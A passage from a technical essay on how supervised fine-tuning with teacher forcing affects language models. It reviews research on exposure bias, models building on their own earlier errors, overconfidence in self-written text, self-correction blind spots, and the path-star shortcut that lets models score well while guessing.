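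The largest limitation of these experiments as evidence about SFT is that they concern open-ended writing. They measure only fluency, so a model that becomes fluent again after a scrambled passage counts as fully recovered. In the pens problem, the text after "38" was perfectly fluent, so a test like this would not have detected a problem there.

### Exposure bias as a failure to generalise

In 2019, Schmidt took the early findings of He and colleagues as a sign that nobody had managed to separate exposure bias from ordinary imperfection in a model. On this account, a model has to generalise to prefixes that weren't in its training data, whether they come from a new human text or from the model itself. Remedies that mix generated text into training may therefore work simply as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

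Every model gives some probability to sentences that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Schmidt's more useful point is that held-out loss penalises this equally whether the sentences are good or malformed. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ in how much of their output is malformed, and so in how often they continue from malformed text.

Schmidt also expects the problem to be milder in tasks like translation, where the source sentence guides every word and the model's previous words matter less. SFT tasks vary in how much the model depends on its own text. A model that extracts dates from a document can always use the document, but the last line of a long calculation may depend almost entirely on numbers the model wrote itself.

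Arora and colleagues object that Schmidt neither defines exposure bias formally nor shows by experiment that it is a generalisation gap. I think the two views are compatible, since poor generalisation could be why the error rises when the model continues from its own text. But calling exposure bias a generalisation gap doesn't establish whether the error rises, or by how much.

### An error that grows with length

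In 2022 Arora and colleagues supplied a definition. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the model's average error per token on reference prefixes over the first $l$ tokens, and let $R(l)$ be its total error over $l$ tokens on prefixes it wrote itself. They measure both as KL divergences from the correct next-token distribution. The excess accumulated error is

$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\bar\varepsilon}{l\,\bar\varepsilon} \times 100\%.$$

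If a model's error averages 0.1 nats per token on reference prefixes, the error over a 500-token text should total 50 nats. A total of 70 nats on the model's own prefixes would be 40% higher.

The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, which continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the correct distribution. The excess grew almost in proportion to length, and its size depended on how the program chose tokens.

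| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (tracks the five most probable texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the top 100 tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
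| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth in total error as near-quadratic, in line with the worst-case bound for imitation learning. The growth may have a similar shape, but the total is far below the bound. Over 500 tokens, the bound allows a total error 500 times what it would be without accumulation, while the largest total in the table is 1.7 times that baseline. Self-recovery, or something like it, must be preventing most of the possible damage.

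The figure for sampling from the full distribution is the fairest estimate of exposure bias. Always taking the most probable token produces loops that the model would rarely write if it sampled, so part of the 61% comes from the decoding method and would remain even for a model with a very low loss.

They also report that perplexity correlates almost perfectly with error on reference prefixes (0.9997) but only weakly with error per token on prefixes the model generated itself (0.40). The first correlation is nearly automatic because the two quantities differ by a constant. The second was computed across different lengths of text from a single model, so it doesn't show whether perplexity ranks different models correctly.

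### Why the two results differ

He and colleagues found an excess of 0% to 3%, while Arora and colleagues found 39% with the same kind of sampling. Length explains much of the gap. He and colleagues used prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with some checks at 80 and 100, while Arora and colleagues followed the text for about 500. If the excess grows in proportion to length and averages 39% over 500 tokens, the error should be only about 3% higher than normal after 20 tokens and 9% higher after 60. The 3% agrees with what He and colleagues saw, but the 9% doesn't, since their ratio stayed flat as the prefixes got longer.

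The choice of distance probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. He and colleagues used distances with an upper limit, which restricts how much any single prediction can contribute. The second study used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so a token that the model wrongly considers almost impossible can add many nats. A few terrible predictions could therefore dominate the second study's results while barely affecting those of He and colleagues.

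The two studies also use different kinds of reference model to define what is correct. He and colleagues trained their small model on samples from the reference model itself. Arora and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 with a reference version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, so as GPT-2's text moves away from Wikipedia's style, some of the growing distance may reflect the difference in training data. Their reference model was also trained with teacher forcing, and its predictions after a strange, repetitive prefix may be no more correct than those of the model being tested.

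The studies suggest that the harm is small over a sentence or two and noticeable over several hundred tokens, at least in small models writing freely. The measure from 2022 is still in use. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) plots it against answer length for small models trained to imitate larger ones, and reports that matching the larger model's intermediate layers reduces it. The paper applies the measure to instruction-following, though again with models from the GPT-2 generation.

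### A task with a known next step

Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula appeared earlier, designed an arithmetic task that needs no judge, because a program can compute the right next step after any history, even one that contains errors. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and reports the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

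Suppose "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. The correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model reports 59 on the second turn, Sinha and colleagues count −5 as correct on the third, because it is the right update from 59. Their turn accuracy thus leaves out errors that the model only carries forward, which is the separation needed in the pens problem.

They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open chat models, and instructed the models to give only the total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

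A model may become less accurate over a long conversation because of the length itself or because of errors in its earlier answers. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

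Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history increased. Testing such a model only on correct histories, as teacher forcing does, would miss this drop.

Follow-up experiments narrow down the cause. Models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, so the difficulty lies in keeping track of the total. Showing models only their most recent turns improved accuracy, which is consistent with old errors causing new ones, though the shorter context may also have helped. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

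This is the cleanest evidence that errors in a model's context lead to more errors, but it has limits as a measure of exposure bias in SFT. The histories contained artificial errors, which may look stranger than a model's own. They also spanned many turns, while the prefix in SFT is usually part of one answer. For more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because it's often unclear which step in such a task was wrong.

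### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3's developers also used reinforcement learning to train a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out a long passage of reasoning before it answers. In this mode, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step didn't have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Alternatively, the thinking models may avoid the problem because they start each turn afresh. The system deletes their reasoning after each turn, and in the traces the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

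Newer results favour the second explanation. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two failed attempts at the same problem, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Most did worse than with no attempts to look at. These are their success rates on ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each:

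| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |

Ten problems is a small sample, but the pattern also holds on 653 puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these puzzles fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two. Length alone can't explain these drops, because correct drafts generally helped. The new solutions also used operations similar to those in the wrong drafts, in a similar order.

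Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the runs in which a model had correctly rejected the draft without being told. In those runs, one model family did at least as well as it did without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level, so recognising an error is evidently a separate ability from avoiding its influence.

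Both studies can be right. In the running-sum task, a thinking model can ignore its old answers and add up the numbers again, whereas Cheng and colleagues instructed the models to study the failed attempts. Reasoning probably protects a model from earlier mistakes when it can ignore the text containing them, and much less when it has to use that text. The failed attempts came from a few of the strongest open models, so most models were shown another model's mistakes. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved it. The strongest models in the table lost little accuracy, and stronger models are now available.

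*Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solve each problem with and without wrong answers in their earlier turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to solve the same problems reliably in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it fell from 0.30 after two errors to about zero after ten. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, but they do mean that, for some models, reliability in a clean context is a poor guide to reliability after a mistake.

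### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Most of these experiments place the errors in earlier turns or separate drafts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) comes closer to the situation in SFT. It takes a model's written multi-step reasoning from questions it answered correctly, corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue from there.

Another model graded the continuations and found that 28% carried the error through to a wrong final answer, 27% corrected it without being prompted, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning it. Under a simpler grading rule, 43% of the answers were wrong, so the exact split is uncertain.

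Models can therefore self-recover in reasoning as well as in loose prose, so not every wrong step leads to a wrong answer. But the 45% shouldn't all count as recovery, because a model that reaches the right answer while ignoring a corrupted step may never have needed that step. The model could also already solve these questions, which makes recovery easier than on problems at the edge of its ability.

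### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

These results don't show that SFT causes self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues tested finished chat models, which had gone through pretraining, SFT and usually reinforcement learning. Pretraining also uses teacher forcing, so self-conditioning could have arisen before SFT, and later training could have strengthened or weakened it.

Comparisons between base models and their tuned versions do show that later training has some effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that puts a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measures how far it shifts the answer to a different question. An intervention in the same experiment pushed the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions in three base models, 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts, and 96% in one further tuned model. Instruction tuning often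 combines SFT with other methods, so the comparison can't show that SFT caused the change.

A direct test would compare a base model with a copy fine-tuned only on worked solutions. Both models would continue from correct partial solutions and from their own faulty ones, on problems where a program can check each next step. If the gap in accuracy between correct and faulty beginnings were wider after fine-tuning, SFT would have caused the increase. If the gap were the same, the developer's scores would still be too optimistic, but pretraining would be the cause.

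## Why a fine-tuned model trusts what it has written

One explanation for why models build on their own mistakes is that they are trained on answers whose authors usually had some basis for each statement, such as a source or a calculation. A date in a reference answer is therefore evidence about when something happened. Teacher forcing trains the model to continue from such dates, and when the model answers on its own, it continues in the same way from dates it has sampled, which reflect only its own guesses.

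### Two dates

Suppose someone asks for a short history of a bridge, and the model gives equal probability to 1893 and 1897 as the year it opened. One of these years is right, and reference authors give the right year 99% of the time (these numbers are invented). The program picks between the two years at random and draws "1893", which has a 50% chance of being correct.

If a reference author had written it, Bayes' rule would give

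$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99.$$

Unlike an author's choice, the model's choice of "1893" doesn't depend on the true year. The model would have drawn "1893" half the time whether or not it was correct, so both likelihoods are 0.5 and the probability that "1893" is correct stays at 50%.

The rest of the history depends on the year, which determines, for instance, whether the bridge was already open during a flood in 1895. Under teacher forcing, the loss rewards the model for predicting that "1893" will be followed by text about a bridge that really did open in 1893. Over 100 such questions, the model would write with near certainty every time, but about 50 of its answers would be wrong.

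Some of this consistency is useful, because a history should not give two different opening years. It does harm when the model derives further claims from its guess, or has a chance to express doubt and doesn't. Ideally, the model would trust its own text as much as its own accuracy warrants, but the training data reflect the accuracy of the people who wrote them.

### Observing a token and choosing it

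Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, put this argument in formal terms. In their example, one box holds a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one, and a model learns from records that show only the box opened and its contents. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize and $a$ the box opened. Anyone who sees the expert's choice can infer where the prize was. A model that picks a box at random learns nothing about it. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the mathematics of causation, marks a value that someone set instead of observing:

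$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model that treats its own choice of box as evidence of what is inside predicts a prize with certainty, but gets a frog half the time. They call this error a self-delusion.

They apply the same reasoning to text. Suppose a user writes the words $x_1$ and $x_3$, the model writes $x_2$, and $\theta$ stands for whatever human authors know that the text doesn't show. Treating all three words as observations gives

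$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{3} P(x_i \mid \theta, x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the words before $x_i$. The correct version omits the factor for the model's word, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, because $\theta$ had no influence on the word the model chose. In the bridge example, $\theta$ is the true year, and the omitted factor is the 0.99 or 0.01 that turned even odds into near certainty.

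Ortega and colleagues showed how the error can build up in a small simulation with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They had a model of this process imitate the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two runs out of three. When it didn't, it picked the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains the result. If the model counts its choices as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, relative to any other, by 6 (0.6/0.1). A pull that pays nothing divides those odds by 3 (0.75/0.25), so the model doubles a machine's odds every time it loses on it.

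A perfect next-token predictor shows no gap, as noted earlier, because its text statistically matches the reference text, but its answers can still be false of the case at hand. If the model also writes the outcome, its records of opening boxes and finding prizes look exactly like the expert's but don't describe any real box. Ortega and colleagues say that neither more data nor a more capable model removes this bias while $\theta$ stays hidden.

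Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) agree in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, giving the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper and then treats the guess as established. Making the model larger helps with facts like this one or the bridge's opening year, because the larger model may have learned them. It can't help with facts that aren't in the training text, such as what a particular customer said on the phone yesterday.

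The bias is also small when the rest of the context reveals $\theta$, so it should matter less for summarizing a supplied document than for answering from memory. But the prompt in the pens problem contained everything needed, and the model still built on its "38". A 2021 forum post by Gao, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argues that a lack of skill works like a lack of information, which covers this case. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will still use a calculator only as often as they do.

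### What instruction tuning may add

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, and adds a reason why fine-tuning could make the problem worse. When a physics professor writes that a method is the state of the art, a reader who trusts the professor won't expect a later paragraph to retract the claim. Instruction tuning steers a model towards text written by an ideal expert on each question, and such experts rarely retract anything.

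In the bridge example, this changes the assumed reliability of the author. If authors of ordinary web text get the year right 80% of the time, a model that continues text as they would is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If fine-tuning raises the assumed reliability to 99%, the model's overconfidence grows to 49 points, even though its own guesses about the year are no more accurate.

However, according to the post, a model's own text can be informative when it contains reasoning, because writing out a calculation may produce a result that the model couldn't have given immediately.

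*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that SFT implicitly signals that "all preceding steps are correct," so a model never learns to recover from its mistakes. Neither work runs experiments to test its arguments about what training should produce.

A model can also treat its own text as evidence about who is writing. Douglas and colleagues point out that models trained on many different agents learn to infer from each action which agent they are predicting. If so, an obvious mistake suggests to the model that the writer is careless and will probably make more. This could explain self-conditioning, though nobody has shown that it does.

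### Answers beyond the model's knowledge

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a related argument about reference answers, using the example of a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Fine-tuning on the answer, "Solo", trains a model that has already learned this fact to state it, but trains a model that hasn't to produce a name anyway.

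Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorize it, which does little harm. But training is meant to make the model generalize, and what it learns in general from such examples is to make things up. The people who write the answers can't avoid creating such examples, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg expects the same problem when developers train one model on another's answers, since the two know different things.

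Gao's post connects this to the two-dates argument. Imitating someone who knows more is mathematically equivalent to guessing the fact one is missing and then acting as if one had observed it.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, SFT models made things up less often than both base models and models trained further with reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only at the largest model size. The second objection was that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also changes what it knows, so it would learn the fact along with the answer.

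### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The standard experiment bears on the second objection. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, an old Google model, each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts.

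The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best validation accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, most unknown facts remained unlearned, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the copies had memorized everything and the unknown facts did clear harm. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

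where accuracy is a percentage, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that a copy has learned, as shares of the dataset.

Schulman and Goldberg expected a model to invent answers to questions it can't answer, but the harm Gekhman and colleagues measured was mostly the loss of answers the model already had. In a copy trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

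*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier result closer to the prediction. When fine-tuned models are asked questions they can't answer, they imitate the responses paired with unknown examples in the fine-tuning data. If those responses were all confident, the model would answer confidently too.

### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models answering in a word or a sentence, this confidence closely matched accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain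 that a model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could lower its loss by a simple shift in probability, and that pretraining should find such easy gains.

The model in the bridge example is in this situation before it picks a year. Its uncertainty shows up across many samples, but each answer gives one year without qualification.

Calibration is usually worse after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their base versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

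| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The tuned models were more accurate but less well calibrated. As with the earlier comparison of base and tuned models, the table can't show whether SFT caused the worse calibration.

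*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines SFT alone, and its results are much more mixed. Across 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and 12 ways of computing confidence, calibration got worse in 112 (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The paper measures how well confidence ranks good answers above bad ones, so a model that became equally overconfident about everything would show no change. Confidence scores based on token probabilities did tend towards overconfidence after SFT. In one example, a model gave a correct answer about lightning with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning, and a wrong one with 0.70 afterwards.

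Overconfidence may also have a cause unrelated to teacher forcing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. On such a test, guessing 1893 scores half a point more on average than admitting ignorance, so developers who select models by benchmark score will favour those that guess.

### The same words in another turn

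Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested directly whether a model is more confident in its own words than in someone else's. They put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was in it. On MMLU, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The extra confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right.

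SFT could produce this pattern, because the text in the model's turn came from reference authors and the text in the user's turn came from people asking for help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead suggest that the model assumes it wouldn't have given an answer it wasn't confident in. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also attributed all four options for each question to the model, including ones the model would never have chosen, so it measures the effect of labeling an answer as the model's own, not the effect of the model sampling a guess.

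Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used the same swap to study error correction. If a user's message includes the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually correct it. If the same claim appears in the model's own turn, it often leaves it there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's turn}}.$$

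Across 14 open models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. These models could therefore fix many errors that they left uncorrected in their own text.

That figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound, since a model that misses an error in both places may lack the knowledge to correct it or may fail to use that knowledge. Even so, the blind spot may account for only a small part of the errors that models leave uncorrected in practice.

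Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several widely used SFT datasets, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that could introduce a correction. In two datasets of reasoning written by models, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. This shows that the right data can largely remove the problem, but not that the lack of such data caused it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier work does not formally explain why generating a token should make an error in it harder to detect.

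### Objections

Pretraining text includes errata, arguments and forum posts in which people change their minds, so a model has seen wrong statements followed by corrections. This is evidence against the strong claim that models never learn to recover from errors, and Tsui's results support the objection. Adding the single word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89% without any training, so the models could already correct themselves but rarely did. These results don't count against the weaker claim that fine-tuning makes recovery less likely.

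Another objection is that a model may recognize its own output and so could learn to give it less weight. Tsui found a pattern in two models' internal activity that distinguishes the model's turn from the user's. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for the user's turn made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns. But the pattern tracks whose turn the text is in, which can differ from who wrote it. And in the experiments above, models trusted text more when it was marked as their own, so recognizing their output doesn't by itself make them more cautious.

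Models trained by reinforcement learning do backtrack. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post describes a passage in which OpenAI's o1 begins to state a fact it hasn't worked out yet, then goes back to work it out. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

One of those was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples. When a school maths solution contained an inserted error, the model reached the right answer 91.6% of the time if the error was in its own turn and 88.9% if it was in the user's. Its reasoning training was supervised and used text written by another model, which included mistakes and corrections. SFT can therefore teach a model to question its own text if the reference answers contain examples of this.

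## How the reference answer gives away its own next words

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can stop a model from ever becoming an accurate predictor. The visible part of a reference answer can make the rest so easy to predict that the model never learns how to begin an answer. Most of the problems described so far begin only when a model departs from the reference answer, and the $(1-e)^T$ formula assumes that the model predicts accurately until its first mistake.

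### The path-star task

Their demonstration is a puzzle about finding a path. A path-star graph has a central node with several paths leading outwards, all of the same length, which never meet. Here is one with three paths of three nodes each:

- 10 → 23 → 7 → 41
- 10 → 35 → 62 → 18
- 10 → 54 → 9 → 80

The model's prompt describes this layout only as a list of its nine connections, written as pairs in random order ("62 18", "10 54", "7 41" and so on), always with the node nearer the centre first. It then gives the centre, 10, and a goal, 18. The reference answer is the path between them: 10, 35, 62, 18. Each example has new numbers in a new order, so memorizing old paths doesn't help.

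The puzzle is easy to solve backwards from 18. Only one pair ends in 18, so 62 must come before it. Only one pair ends in 62, so the path must start with 35. Solving it forwards from the centre looks harder, because three pairs begin with 10 and nothing in them shows which one leads to 18.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model is given "10, 35" when it predicts the next node. It can find the pair that begins with 35 and copy the other number, 62, then do the same with 62 to get 18. This works for every node except the first one after the centre, and it doesn't require the model to use the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

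To predict the first node, the model has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything. The later nodes could have helped it learn to do this, since they are the intermediate steps. But once the shortcut predicts them perfectly, their loss is close to zero and they stop influencing training.

That leaves the loss on the first node, which doesn't fall with partial progress. A model that gets all but one of the backward steps right still ends up at the wrong node. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue informally that training then becomes a blind search through combinations of operations. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only the correct one would lower the loss.

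### High scores from a guess

Suppose a graph has $d$ paths, with $L$ nodes to predict after the centre. A model that has learned only the shortcut divides its probability equally among the $d$ possible first nodes and predicts the others with certainty. Its scores are

$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1/d + L - 1}{L}, \qquad \text{per-token loss} = \frac{\ln d}{L}.$$

With five paths, they come out as follows:

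| Nodes to predict | Token accuracy | Per-token loss | Correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 0.32 nats | 20% |
| 12 | 93.3% | 0.13 nats | 20% |
| 20 | 96% | 0.08 nats | 20% |

The middle row has the same token accuracy, 93.3%, as the training log described earlier. A model can reach that accuracy while guessing the only part of the answer that matters. There is no reason to think the earlier run failed in this way, because it used worked solutions.

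Longer paths improve both scores without making the model any better. The loss summed over the whole path is always $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, which correctly implies a 20% chance of writing the right path, but dividing it by the path's length hides this. Printing the loss for each position would expose the problem, because the loss is 1.61 nats at the first node and zero everywhere else.

This failure differs from exposure bias because it occurs before the model has written anything of its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no program wrapped around such a model could recover a plan from it. That seems too strong for this task, since a program can easily check whether a path ends at the goal. With five paths, ten random attempts would include the right one 89% of the time. But the program is then doing the search, and the number of attempts needed grows fivefold with each further decision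 of this kind.

### What the trained models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a pretrained GPT-2 Large, a smaller transformer and a Mamba model, which is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. Each had 200,000 examples, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of correct answers:

| Paths | Nodes to predict | Standard training | First node as the only target | Reversed path | Teacherless |
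|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Standard training did about as well as guessing. The other two models were no better, and Mamba got 20.2% with five paths.

To check for the shortcut, the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. On all but the 20-path graphs, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer was given the correct first node, it completed even paths of about 40 nodes almost perfectly. Errors therefore hardly accumulated, and nearly all failures came from the first choice.

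In reversed training, the reference answer runs from the goal back to the centre, so each node can be found from the previous one with a single lookup. With this training, models that had been guessing solved almost every graph.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the reference answer in the model's input with a row of identical placeholders. The model has to predict every node from the prompt alone, so it can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large solved several kinds of graph this way, and it learned the later nodes first, as we would expect if it worked backwards. On the other kinds, it couldn't fit even the training data. The small transformer solved only the easiest graphs, and Mamba solved none.

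Training on the first node alone also removes the shortcut, but it didn't help. The shortcut hurts learning because it leaves the model to learn to predict the first node without help from the other targets, which is too hard.

### When the reasoning contains the answer

A worked solution resembles a reversed path because each step comes before the result that depends on it, so SFT on worked solutions avoids much of the path-star problem. A reference answer that states its conclusion first is closer to the original task, because the model must produce the conclusion before any of the reasoning.

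Worked solutions create a different problem for the scores. If the reference answer to the pens problem ends "36 − 6 = 30. The answer is 30.", then under teacher forcing the model can predict the last "30" by copying the number a few tokens earlier. To use invented numbers, a model might reach 30 in only 40% of its own attempts but give the final "30" a probability of 0.99 after the reference reasoning, which is a loss of 0.01 nats on that token. The loss on the final token here measures little more than copying, though a developer might expect it to be the best measure of whether the model can solve the problem.

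van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, provide the nearest thing to a measurement. They showed models a growing share of a reference solution and recorded how often the models then reached the right answer. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and two much harder tests. For the harder problems, the researchers reworded the solutions to leave out the final answer. Accuracy rose smoothly with the share shown, but it changed little until most of the solution was visible.

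So a model may finish a nearly complete solution without being able to copy the answer, and still be unable to solve the problem from the beginning. The experiment differs slightly from teacher forcing, because the partial solution was a hint in the prompt and the models then generated their own answers. A direct test would score the final token twice for each problem, once after the reference reasoning and once after the model's own.

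Token-by-token losses also show how much of a solution is easy to predict once the earlier part is visible. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measures these losses before and after SFT on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats rose from about 55% to about 75%. Many of these were routine, like those in "3 + 2 = 5". Tokens that turn the reasoning in a new direction still had an average loss of about 1.5 nats, though some of that may just be because good solutions vary.

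Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about final answers in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They argue that SFT gives final answers too little weight because they are so short. They add a second stage of training in which the model still sees the reference reasoning, but only the final answer counts towards the loss. Their main score combines accuracy (70%) with correct formatting (30%). For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.77 with ordinary SFT to 0.80 with tags that separate the reasoning from the answer, and to 0.84 when they also added the second stage. The second stage helped less, or not at all, for some other combinations of model and dataset.

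Training on final answers can evidently be useful. On one maths dataset, the second stage raised the score from 0.70 to 0.86, which is more than better formatting alone could explain. If predicting final answers were pure copying, this extra training should have achieved very little. But the teacher-forced loss on final answers is still not a good measure of problem-solving, because the model is given the reference reasoning when the loss is computed, and that reasoning mostly determines the answer.

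### Is the shortcut really to blame?

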